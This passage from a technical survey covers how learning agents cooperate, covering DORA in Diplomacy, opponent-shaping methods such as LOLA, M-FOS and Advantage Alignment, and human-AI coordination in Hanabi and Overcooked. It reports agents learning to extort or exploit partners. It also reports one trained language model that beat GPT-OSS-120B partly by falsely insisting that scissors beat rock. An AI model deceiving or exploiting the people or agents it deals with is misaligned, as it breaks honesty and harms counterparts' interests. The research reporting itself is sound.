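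4. *Play and update.* Each player usually follows the equilibrium and sometimes tries a random candidate. The policy network learns to propose the orders that the equilibrium used, and the value network learns from the positions they led to.

The value update is

V(s) ← (1 − α)V(s) + α(r(s) + γ Σ_a σ(a)V(f(s, a)))

where s is the position, r(s) is any reward received there, a is one combination of all players' orders, σ(a) is its probability in the equilibrium, and f(s, a) is the position that follows. The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate, and γ discounts later rewards. In effect, a position becomes worth what the players can expect one turn later if everyone plays the equilibrium. With seven players there are 50^7 combinations, or about 780 billion, so DORA estimates the sum from a sample.

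Step 3 adapts a method called *double oracle*, which solves a small version of a game, adds each player's best response from the full game, and repeats. DORA needs it because good orders can be extremely rare. In one game against a person, an earlier version of the agent had an army deep in Austrian territory and treated it as safe. Only two of Austria's more than 4 million possible combinations of orders would dislodge the army. Human players quickly found the answer, which the earlier version had never proposed but the finished DORA did.

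### Superhuman with two players

Bakhtin and colleagues first trained DORA on *France vs. Austria*, a popular two-player variant with the usual map and rules. Players still choose from an enormous number of possible orders each turn, but they cannot form alliances, and the guarantee for self-play holds in principle.

Five people ranked between 1st and 29th on a major Diplomacy site played 26 counted games against DORA, after as many practice games as they liked. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side, for an overall score of 87%. The team then corrected for luck. For each turn, they compared the value of the orders DORA randomly drew with the average value over all the orders it might have drawn, given what the opponent did, and subtracted the difference from the result. The corrected score was 78%, with a standard error of 4 points.

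DORA had therefore learned to handle Diplomacy's orders better than the best humans. An agent trained specifically to beat it won 90.5% of the time, so DORA was still some way from an equilibrium.

### One among six

For the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA from scratch again and compared it with DipNet and with SearchBot, which imitates people and looks one turn ahead. They also trained a *human-started* variant, which began with networks trained on human games. During its training, all the candidate orders came from a fixed model that imitates people. Each number in the table is the average score of one copy of the agent on the left playing against six copies of the agent at the top.

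| One agent | Six DipNets | Six SearchBots | Six DORAs | Six human-started agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-started agent | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

One DORA playing against six SearchBots scored 11.0%, somewhat below the 14.3% expected if all seven players were equally strong, while one SearchBot playing against six DORAs scored 1.1%. The team also trained DORA a second time with a different random seed, which changes only the chance events in training. When one of the two resulting agents played against six copies of the other, it scored 7.5%. With the roles reversed, the other agent scored 3.2%.

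### Why this doesn't look like weak play

Neither DORA nor SearchBot scored above 14.3%, an equal share among seven players, when it played alone against six copies of the other. The same was true of the two DORA runs, and of DORA and the human-started agent. In each pair, the agent with six copies at the table had the advantage, so a single number can't measure each agent's skill. If it could, the better agent would have scored above 14.3% even when it played alone.

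This pattern doesn't appear when both agents learned from people. The human-started agent scored 36.3% among SearchBots, while SearchBot scored 0.5% among human-started agents, so the human-started agent was better in both arrangements. SearchBot was also better than DipNet in both arrangements. The newer network design doesn't explain the 36.3%, because SearchBot retrained with it scored only 13.9% among the original SearchBots.

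The rules of support provide a likely mechanism. Two players who would both gain from attacking a third still have to settle which of them attacks, which one supports, and where. Since support has to match the move exactly, each way of dividing the job can be stable once everyone expects it. Six copies of DORA share these expectations, so their orders fit together, while a newcomer supports moves that nobody makes and attacks without the support it expected. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore read the results as evidence that the training runs reached different, incompatible equilibria.

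The runs may not have reached equilibria. Regret matching isn't guaranteed to find one with seven players, and DORA was easy to exploit even with two players. The scores show more directly that the runs developed incompatible conventions.

Weak play may also account for part of DORA's trouble. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues retrained DORA for a tournament in which it averaged 13% among people. They then asked three experts to review some of its games without telling them which agent had played. The experts criticized its openings and defence as well as its cooperation, and one saw easily avoidable blunders even when DORA was working alone. Poor cooperation and weak play are hard to separate, because an agent that has only played copies of itself rarely sees the positions that people create, and its value network may misjudge them.

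### Would a much larger run do better?

The team used smaller networks for seven-player DORA than for the two-player version, which had needed 192 graphics processors and about a week for each of its two training stages. They did this because seven-player games last four to five times as long and each turn takes more computation to solve. The team also had only two runs to compare.

Some results suggest that better training would help. An agent trained from scratch without double oracle scored 3.5% among SearchBots, and another 60,000 training updates with double oracle raised its score to 8.0%. If DORA scored poorly because it missed tactics, a larger run might get it past 14.3%.

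But the human-started agent got worse among human-like players the longer it trained. Its score among SearchBots was 36.3% after 50,000 updates, 34.3% after 100,000 and 28.4% after 300,000. A version whose own policy network proposed the orders during training scored 20.5% after 100,000 updates and 18.6% after 300,000. The 2022 study also compared agents' most likely orders with the orders people gave in about 630 human games. The orders of DORA and the version that proposed its own orders matched people's less often as training went on.

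More training thus seems to improve an agent's tactics but erode any human conventions it started with. DORA starts without any and could learn them only by chance. The experiments don't show how well an agent with much better tactics, but different conventions from people's, would do in games with them.

Recent evidence on large-scale self-play still comes from games with two sides. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that learned an online strategy game without training on human games and topped the public one-on-one rankings for two months. Its developers also released a simulator for team games and free-for-alls, but left learning in those settings to future work.

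## Can self-interested learners discover reciprocity on their own?

Incompatible conventions explain at least part of DORA's trouble with unfamiliar partners, but learners can also fail to cooperate, as in Matching, because neither gains by moving first. Researchers usually study this problem in the *iterated prisoner's dilemma*, where two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, used these payoffs, with yours first:

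| | They cooperate | They defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You cooperate | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| You defect | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating always lowers your own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. In a single round, both players therefore defect and get −2 each, although they would get −1 each if both cooperated.

Repetition makes reciprocity possible. A player using *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. If you always defect against tit-for-tat, you get 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round, whereas cooperating gets you −1 in every round. In a long game, two tit-for-tat players are therefore in equilibrium. So are two players who always defect, because neither gains by cooperating alone.

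Ordinary learners, called *naive learners* because they treat the other player as a fixed part of the environment, nearly always end up defecting. Early in training, the other player's moves are close to random and hardly depend on what the learner does, so defecting earns 1 more per round. Both learners shift towards defection, and soon there is no cooperation left to reciprocate. In 50 training runs by Foerster and colleagues, pairs of naive learners ended with an average of −1.98 per round.

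### Learning from how the other player learns

*Opponent shaping* is a family of methods in which an agent takes into account how its behaviour changes what the other player learns. Foerster and colleagues introduced the first well-known one, LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two players' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected scores. A naive learner changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁ fastest, written ∇₁V₁. LOLA assumes that player 2 is about to take a step of this kind, η∇₂V₂, and tries to raise the score player 1 will have afterwards:

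θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

Here δ and η are the players' step sizes. The term δ∇₁V₁ is the naive learner's step. The correction after it multiplies how much player 1 gains from a change in player 2's policy (∇₂V₁) by how much player 1's policy affects what player 2 learns (∇₁∇₂V₂). In a one-round game the correction is zero, because defecting raises player 2's payoff by exactly 1 whatever player 1 does.

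A simplified repeated game shows the correction at work. Player 1 answers defection with defection, and answers cooperation with cooperation with probability r. Player 2 cooperates with probability q in every round. Over a long game, their average scores are:

V₁ = −2 + 2q − qr

V₂ = −2 − q + 2qr

Suppose r and q are both 0.5, δ is 0.1 and η is 0.5.

- *Naive step.* Returning a favour costs player 1 something, so V₁ changes with r at a rate of −q, or −0.5. The learner lowers r by 0.05, to 0.45.
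- *LOLA step.* V₁ changes with q at a rate of 2 − r, or 1.5. Raising r also increases player 2's incentive to cooperate, at a rate of 2. The correction is 0.1 × 0.5 × 1.5 × 2 = 0.15, so r rises by 0.10, to 0.6.

Player 2 gains from cooperating more often only if 2r − 1 is positive. The naive step lowers this value from zero to −0.1, so player 2 next learns to defect more, while the LOLA step raises it from zero to 0.2, so player 2 next learns to cooperate more.

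In the experiments, each policy had five probabilities of cooperating: one for the opening round and one for each possible result of the previous round. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, while pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98. Foerster and colleagues put the probability that the agents played tit-for-tat at 81% for LOLA and 20.8% for naive learners. The average scores are easier to interpret, since naive learners could average −1.98 only by almost always defecting. LOLA also scored higher against either kind of opponent. Against a naive learner, a LOLA agent scored −1.28 and another naive learner scored −1.99. Against a LOLA agent, another LOLA agent scored −1.04 and a naive learner scored −1.54.

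LOLA requires access to the other player's parameters, which a real opponent wouldn't reveal. Foerster and colleagues tried estimating them from the opponent's moves in the *Coin Game*, where a red and a blue player collect coins on a small grid. Any coin earns a player 1 point, but taking a coin of the other player's colour makes the other player lose 2 points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's parameters and about 60% when they had to estimate them.

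LOLA also assumes that the other player is a naive learner, which is wrong when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt itself. This can be disastrous in Chicken, where two drivers head for each other and each can swerve or go straight. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) found in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* that two LOLA agents averaged about −86 in a version where a crash gave each driver a payoff of −100.

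### From reciprocity to extortion

Lu and colleagues' own method, M-FOS, needs no model of how the other player learns. It finds out by trial and error what its behaviour does to the other player over many updates:

1. Both players start with random policies and play an episode, which is a complete repeated game.
2. The other player updates its policy by whatever method it uses.
3. M-FOS looks at both players' latest policies and chooses its own policy for the next episode.
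4. After 100 episodes, M-FOS adjusts the way it chooses policies, so as to raise its total score over all 100. The process then starts again with new random policies.

M-FOS can learn to give up points in early episodes if doing so changes the other player's behavior in a way that earns M-FOS more points later. In small games such as the prisoner's dilemma, it needs access to the other player's current policy, but in the Coin Game it observes only past play.

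Against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and the learner −2.14. In the same test, LOLA had averaged only −1.30 and the learner −1.52. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between exploiting it and defecting outright. The learner would have done better by always defecting, which guarantees at least −2, but its updates were too small for it to adapt in time.

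M-FOS also found a subtler form of exploitation. Lu and colleagues trained it against an opponent that could see its next policy and work out the best response. M-FOS averaged −0.71 with a policy close to *zero-determinant extortion*, which William Press and Freeman Dyson had described in 2012. In the simplified game above, with r at 0.6, player 2 still gains by cooperating, so a self-interested player 2 will learn to always cooperate. Player 1 then averages −0.6 and player 2 averages −1.8, whereas full reciprocity would give each of them −1. Compared with mutual defection, player 1 gains seven times as much as player 2.

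Two M-FOS agents trained together scored −1.01 each, mostly through tit-for-tat. Lu and colleagues first trained each agent against naive learners, then gradually replaced those learners with the other M-FOS agent. The 2023 paper *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* also reports extortion-like policies from every shaping method tested in a longer prisoner's dilemma.

### Alliances among three players

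LOLA and M-FOS were tested on pairs, but an alliance also has outsiders, who may benefit when it fails to form. Hughes and colleagues studied this in a three-player game called Gifting. Each player starts with five chips of their own colour and, on each turn, either gives one to another player or throws it away. When all players have run out of their own colour, whoever holds the most chips gets 1 point, and tied winners share it.

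If everyone throws their chips away, all three players tie and get 1/3 each. Two players who swap chips can shut out the third and get 1/2 each, but either would do better by accepting chips and giving none back. Ordinary learners soon stopped giving chips. When Hughes and colleagues replaced one learner with a program that copied another player's gifts, the player being copied learned to give. A learner could therefore respond to reciprocity from another player, but a group of learners didn't develop it on their own.

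The result changed when players could make binding contracts. On each turn, every player could propose a contract that named a partner and an action for each of them. If two players proposed the same contract, both had to carry it out. Two learners with this option consistently shut out a third learner without it. When all three could make contracts, they competed for partners and threw away fewer chips.

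Hughes and colleagues also tried contracts that players could break. Signers had six turns to do what they promised and lost 1 point if they didn't. These contracts were harder to learn to use because untrained agents act at random and break their promises, which teaches them to avoid signing. To counter this, the researchers made agents propose randomly chosen contracts at least half the time during training. The agents eventually learned to keep their promises and form alliances, though they exchanged fewer chips than under binding contracts. In both versions, unlike in Diplomacy, the game enforced the agreements.

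### Language models trained to reciprocate

Language models have learned from human writing and often cooperate before they are trained on a game. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether this tendency survives ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained models from several families against copies of themselves in three two-player games, and all of them became greedy. In the prisoner's dilemma, which the researchers disguised by calling the moves A and B, the models started out partly cooperative and moved towards defecting every time.

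The team then adapted an opponent-shaping method called *Advantage Alignment*. Ordinary training reinforces an action according to its *advantage*, which is how much better the agent does after that action than it would on average. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage in round t, A₁(t), with

A₁(t) + βγA₂(t) Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) A₁(k)

where A₂ is the partner's advantage, β sets the strength of the extra term and γ gives recent rounds more weight. The sum measures how well agent 1 has been doing lately. If it is positive, training reinforces actions that help the partner, and if it is negative, training reinforces actions that hurt the partner. The update rule thus contains a form of reciprocity from the start. It needs both agents' rewards during training, but the finished model sees only its own side of the game.

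The most demanding test was *Trust-and-Split*, in which two players divide ten coins in each round. Each player privately holds rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange one message each and then say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they get coins in proportion to their requests. The players do best together if they reveal their hands honestly and give all the coins to the player with the winning hand, which averages 50 points each per round. Piche and colleagues compared three kinds of agent, all based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The *greedy* agents had ordinary training, while the *cooperative* agents were trained to maximize both players' total score.

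| First agent | Second agent | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The greedy agents were honest about their hands but asked for all the coins. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment recovered most of the lost value and gave greedy partners little to exploit, though they took some advantage of unconditional cooperators. The method's results varied a lot between runs. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and training broke down in all three runs with a different model, Olmo 3.

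Piche and colleagues also trained new agents to do as well as possible against a fixed opponent. When the opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, the new agent learned to exploit it, sometimes by insisting that scissors beat rock. Against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent did best by cooperating.

Other training can push language models away from reciprocity. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted the M-FOS approach to a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The shaping agent's prompt included a running count of past results, and the agent updated only after its opponent had learned from five 20-round games. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection gave each player 1 point per round. The shaping agent scored 3.96 points per round, while its opponent scored 0.10.

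The researchers then changed the shaping agent's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best result. The same method led both models to cooperate, and the opponent's score rose to 2.86. Whether shaping helped or hurt the opponent depended on what the shaping agent was rewarded for. In practice, a developer may simply reward a negotiating agent for its own gains. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model trained this way, which captured more than twice as much of the available surplus as frontier models including GPT-5.4.

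### What the partner has to be like

LOLA and M-FOS shape a partner that updates its policy between games. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, showed how agents can learn reciprocity with partners that adapt during a single game. They trained small sequence models, which choose each move based on the game's full history. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a randomly generated fixed policy, and had to work out from 100 rounds of play which kind of partner it had.

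These agents learned to cooperate, and further experiments suggest why. Practice with varied partners taught an agent to adapt quickly, and a second agent could then learn to exploit that adaptation to extort it. When two extorting agents trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Agents ended up defecting if they trained only with other learners or were told who their partner was.

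*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) went further by having a program search for the learning rule itself. The resulting rule, DUOS, uses only the agent's own payoffs and the moves it observes. In the prisoner's dilemma, two DUOS agents developed reciprocity, cooperating in 99.8% of their final rounds, and agents from separate training runs also cooperated. But DUOS exploited a naive learner, which ended up cooperating 92.9% of the time while DUOS cooperated only 16.4% of the time.

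Lee and colleagues' tournament also shows how fragile these methods can be. In Chicken, M-FOS and a related method kept going straight and DUOS didn't give way, so they mostly crashed. The team suspects that M-FOS and the related method had learned mainly to exploit, because they had trained only against naive learners. The team left out the original small-network version of Advantage Alignment because it failed their reproduction tests.

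When Paquette and colleagues presented DipNet in 2019, they called it an open question whether LOLA and similar methods could scale to Diplomacy. The later experiments described here still used much smaller games, nearly all with two players. The methods also relied on far more practice than people could provide. Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 games when LOLA had to learn from sampled play. A version of DUOS trained only with its own copies still needed nine or ten matches to settle into cooperation with a new copy.

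None of these experiments tested an agent with people. A person might not behave like a naive learner, which changes its policy in small steps and so keeps cooperating long after it should have stopped. Lu and colleagues point out that a player who realizes that an extortioner can change its policy could, in principle, punish the extortioner until it does.

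## Can an agent learn to work with people without studying human play?

In a game where all players share one score, nobody can gain by exploiting a partner. If two competent agents still fail to cooperate, it is probably because their habits don't match. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in the games Hanabi and Overcooked.

Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards except their own, tests communication. A team has hint tokens and three lives. It loses a life each time someone plays a card out of order, and the game ends when all three are gone.

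Overcooked is a cooking video game that tests how well players move around each other and divide the work. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version for research. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and serve it, as many times as they can before time runs out. Each kitchen poses a different problem. In Coordination Ring, for example, the cooks share a narrow loop and block each other unless they go around it in the same direction.

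### When a partner makes a mistake

Carroll and colleagues use two tiny games to explain why self-play agents can beat people but fail to help them. In the zero-sum game, the agent goes right because that guarantees it 3 points even against the best reply, and it gets 7 if the opponent replies badly. In the game with a shared score, the agent goes left because that can lead to the best joint result, worth 8. If the partner replies badly, both get 1, the worst result in the game.

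The team then tested whether a model of human play would help. They recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and used half of them to train a behavioural clone. They trained an agent to score as highly as possible with that clone as its partner. Sixty people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one of three agents: the one trained with the clone, a self-play agent, or an agent from a population that had trained together. The agent trained with the clone scored significantly higher overall than either of the others. It was ahead in three kitchens and about level with the better of the other agents in the remaining two.

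In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents usually stuck to one direction and kept colliding with people until the person gave way. The agent trained with the human model tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions. Its advantage was smaller with real people than with a simulated person, perhaps because real people learned to work around the other agents' habits.

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. A behavioural clone acts more erratically than a self-play partner, so training with one might prepare an agent for more situations even if the clone did not resemble people. They thought this explanation unlikely, but if it were correct, varied artificial partners could replace human data.

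### Private codes

Self-play agents in Hanabi develop codes that outsiders can't understand. As in the earlier north-or-south game, luck at the start of training can determine which convention they adopt. If one copy happens to hint "red" when its partner's newest card is playable, and the partner plays that card, training strengthens both habits. In another run, "red" may come to mean something else.

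*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) tested 12 agents trained separately by a leading self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their training partners but 2.52 with each other. In one pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play its second card.

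### Other-play

Hu and colleagues' remedy, *other-play*, uses the symmetries of a game. A *symmetry* is a relabelling that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged, such as swapping the colours red and blue on every Hanabi card. Self-play agents can base codes on these labels because both copies of the agent see the same ones. Other-play gives each player a different random relabelling in every training game.

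Ordinary self-play maximizes J(π₁, π₂), the expected score of two policies playing together. Other-play maximizes

E_φ[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

where φ is a random relabelling and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy with its labels changed to match.

Suppose you and a stranger each pick one of ten levers and score only if you pick the same one. Nine levers give 1 point and the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the 1-point levers and score 1 in training, but agents from separate runs pick the same lever only one time in nine, so they average 0.11 together. Other-play randomly relabels the nine equivalent levers for the partner during training, so picking one of them averages only 0.11 in training as well. The tenth lever has no equivalent, so relabelling never moves it, and picking it scores 0.9. All other-play agents therefore pick the tenth lever.

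Hanabi's five colours can be rearranged in 120 ways. With other-play, one player may see as red what the other sees as blue, so a convention like "red means play your newest card" stops working in training. Adding other-play raised the average score between separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32. When agents were also trained to predict which cards are playable, the average was 17.65 without other-play and 22.07 with it. The agents' scores with their own training partners stayed at about 24.

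Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. With the other-play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85% of games. When the researchers compared games with the same deck, the other-play agent did better in 15 of 20 cases and worse in three.

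Other-play can't prevent codes that don't depend on the labels it shuffles. For example, one of its agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Other-play also can't discover human customs. In the north-or-south game, the two directions are symmetric, so every policy scores 0.5 under other-play, including the human habit of going north. The designer also has to supply the symmetries, though *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn them, including some that go beyond relabelling.

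### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) changes how an agent interprets its partner's moves. The agent interprets all past moves as if a fixed policy, π₀, had made them, but plans as if everyone will follow the policy it is learning, π₁, from now on. In the simplest version, π₀ chooses moves at random. If a random player tells you that a card is green, you learn that it is green, but you can't infer anything from their decision to mention it.

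The agent values its situation as

V(h) = E_{s∼B₀(h)}[V₁(s)]

h is everything the player has observed, and B₀(h) gives the probability of each possible true state s, assuming past moves followed π₀. V₁(s) is the expected score from s if everyone follows π₁.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with a game in which Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog and Bob tries to guess which it is. The team gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Bob can also decline to guess, which earns 0.5. Self-play agents agree on a code in which Alice uses a lamp to signal the pet, and they score 10. But in about half of the separate runs the agents choose the opposite code, so agents from different runs score 10 in some pairings and −10 in others.

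An off-belief agent playing Alice would compare her options like this:

- *Use the lamp.* Bob treats the signal as random, so a guess is worth 0 on average. He declines and the team gets 0.5.
- *End the game.* The rules give the team 1 point.
- *Remove a barrier.* This costs 5 points but lets Bob see the pet. He guesses correctly, and the team gets 10 − 5 = 5.

In every run, the agents chose to remove the barrier, so agents from different runs also scored 5 points together. Agents trained against a random partner instead ended the game for 1 point, because a random Bob may guess wrong even after he sees the pet.

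Designers can repeat the method to add inference in steps. A level-2 agent assumes that past moves were made by a level-1 agent, which tends to share useful facts. If its partner passes up a move that looks good, the level-2 agent can infer that the partner knows a reason against it. In theory, a given starting policy leads to only one possible result at each level, so separate runs should produce the same result. The table gives average Hanabi scores with three kinds of partner.

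| Training method | Training partner | Agent from another run | Imitator of human players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play | 24.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Other-play | 24.1 | 21.8 | 8.6 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 13.6 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.4 | 23.2 | 16.0 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 16.8 |

The level-1 agent scored almost 21 points without any conventions, mostly by playing cards whose colour and number it knew. Other-play agents worked almost as well with each other as off-belief agents did, but scored about half as much with the human imitator. How well agents from separate runs play together is therefore a poor guide to how well they will play with people. Even the best off-belief agent scored about seven points lower with the human imitator.

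### Fictitious co-play

In Overcooked, players can watch each other and adjust, so an agent doesn't have to settle on one convention in advance. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an agent to adapt by giving it many different partners. Their method, *fictitious co-play*, has two stages:

1. Train 32 self-play agents separately, so that they develop different conventions. Save three versions of each: untrained, half as good as the finished agent, and finished.
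2. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from these 96 versions. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

The unfinished versions stand in for people who are still learning the game. With a partner that imitated people, an agent that had trained with both finished and unfinished partners averaged 10.6 deliveries per game, compared with 4.7 for one that had trained only with finished partners. Adding partners with different network designs didn't help. Training with a much larger pool of 128 self-play agents and their earlier versions gave about the same result, 10.8 deliveries.

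Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games in five kitchens, with partners from every training method. People made significantly more deliveries with the fictitious co-play agent than with agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with a human model. They also preferred it to each of the others, although the preference over the agent trained with a human model was barely significant (p = 0.047). It used both cooking pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

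These results support the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely. But the human model in this comparison was built from only half the data from five games per kitchen, so a better model might have won. Strouse and colleagues also used a human imitator to choose the size of the partner pool, so human data played a small role in the design.

Varied training partners also have the same preferences, because they all learn from the same reward. An agent trained with them can't learn to accommodate a person whose preferences differ. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where cooks can make either onion or tomato soup. When a person collected only tomatoes, a fictitious co-play agent still added onions, which made the soup worthless.

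### When people dislike a capable partner

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) recorded scores and asked people what they thought of their partners. Twenty-nine adults played three games with an other-play agent and three with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules, without knowing which was which. The two agents' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but participants preferred SmartBot on all seven questions about trust, understanding, skill and similar qualities.

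Three participants scored 24 in at least one game with the other-play agent. Over three games each, they totalled 57, 68 and 70 points with it, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three still gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. The other-play agent frustrated people by failing to act on their hints, and some gave up trying to work with it. Experienced players rated it much lower than novices did. SmartBot uses common human conventions, so experienced players could probably apply more of what they knew with it.

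*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger study in which 241 people each played with two of eight agents, four games per agent. Off-belief agents received some of the highest teamwork ratings, so a learned partner doesn't have to be unpopular. The team's score correlated only weakly with people's ratings of the agent (0.35, or 0.20 excluding an agent that moved at random).

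Visible mistakes seem to have mattered more. Participants could press a button to mark a move as questionable. In 43% of the cases where they marked an agent's play of a card, the agent already had enough information to determine that the card was unplayable. Ordinary training penalizes these mistakes only by the points lost and ignores their effect on people's trust.

People also seem to notice when a partner understands more than a hint's literal meaning. *The Convention Gap* (2026) describes an earlier Hanabi study with 246 completed surveys. In that study, 41% of the people who played with an agent designed to use implied meanings thought it was human, compared with 24% of those who played with another agent.

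### Newer methods and language models

Later work has mostly tried to make the training partners more useful. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained agents on deliberately different conventions and tested them with 25 people in Coordination Ring. Of the four agents, only the resulting one scored higher with people than an expert human partner did (p = 0.045). *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners. Its agent worked better with unfamiliar artificial partners, including some that imitated people, than agents from earlier methods did.

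Agents still work less well with people than with other programs. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played Overcooked with agents trained on partners that avoid certain situations and so play imperfectly. The agents coordinated well with the people, but scores were generally lower than when agents played with each other, which the paper attributes to differences in the participants' experience.

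*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) introduced a standard test for Hanabi that doesn't require recruiting people. The researchers trained stand-ins for human players on 147,621 games from an online Hanabi site, first by imitation and then by self-play with a penalty for departing from human moves. Entrants may train their agents on only 3,079 of those games. The agents then play 1,000 test games with the stand-ins, which stay on the organizers' server so that nobody can train with them.

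Dizdarević and colleagues tested off-belief learning, fictitious co-play, an agent trained with a human imitator and an agent built on the language model DeepSeek-R1. They concluded that all these approaches have significant difficulty producing partners suited to people. However, the test only measures compatibility with players on one site, who share a large set of conventions that someone at a board game club may never have learned.

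Even human experts have trouble playing with strangers. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), experts with more than 500 hours of Hanabi played anonymously with a range of people. Two agents that had learned from human games did better overall, one of which used piKL, a planning method that penalizes departures from human-like moves. The experts clearly did better than the agents only when their partners were also experts.

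Language models can let people and agents agree on a convention by talking. *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (2023) describes an Overcooked partner that people can text or speak to during the game. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a language model writes one decision tree to predict what the partner will do and another to choose the agent's response. Such agents still depend on human data, though, because their underlying models learned from human writing.

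### Rival interests and free language

These methods face new problems in a game like Diplomacy, where players can break their promises. Hanabi's rules require every hint to be true, so an off-belief agent can rely on its literal content. If a Diplomacy agent treated past messages as random, it would learn no more from an offer of support than Bob learned from the lamp, and it would ignore everything people wrote. Higher levels wouldn't help in theory, because a sender whom everyone ignores has no reason to prefer one message to another.

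Other-play has a related difficulty with language. English works only because its speakers share arbitrary labels, and the word "support" could have meant "attack". An agent trained not to rely on such labels would be unable to use its partners' language.

Diplomacy's simultaneous orders are a problem for off-belief learning, even without messages. Hu and colleagues (2021) explain that the method no longer has a unique result when players act at the same time. In a single round of the north-or-south game, it is identical to self-play. Designers can convert simultaneous moves into a sequence in which later players can't see earlier moves, but the order they choose may change the result. The paper leaves games with competing interests to future work.

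Fictitious co-play handles simultaneous moves in Overcooked, but following a partner's lead is riskier when interests conflict. In Trust-and-Split, for example, greedy partners exploited the unconditionally cooperative agents. People can also choose their allies in Diplomacy, so they might not help an agent they find as frustrating as the other-play agent in Hanabi. Strouse and colleagues warn that complex games may need an unrealistically large pool of partners to represent enough strategies. Training with self-play partners also wouldn't teach an agent to negotiate in English, however large the pool.

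## How does human data keep a planner compatible with people?

Researchers went back to using records of human games to build agents that could play Diplomacy with people. An agent that imitates those records picks up human habits but usually plays worse than the people it learned from. Planning makes the agent stronger but can make it depart from the habits that let people work with it. Most of the progress has come from combining imitation with planning.

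### Why copies play worse than people

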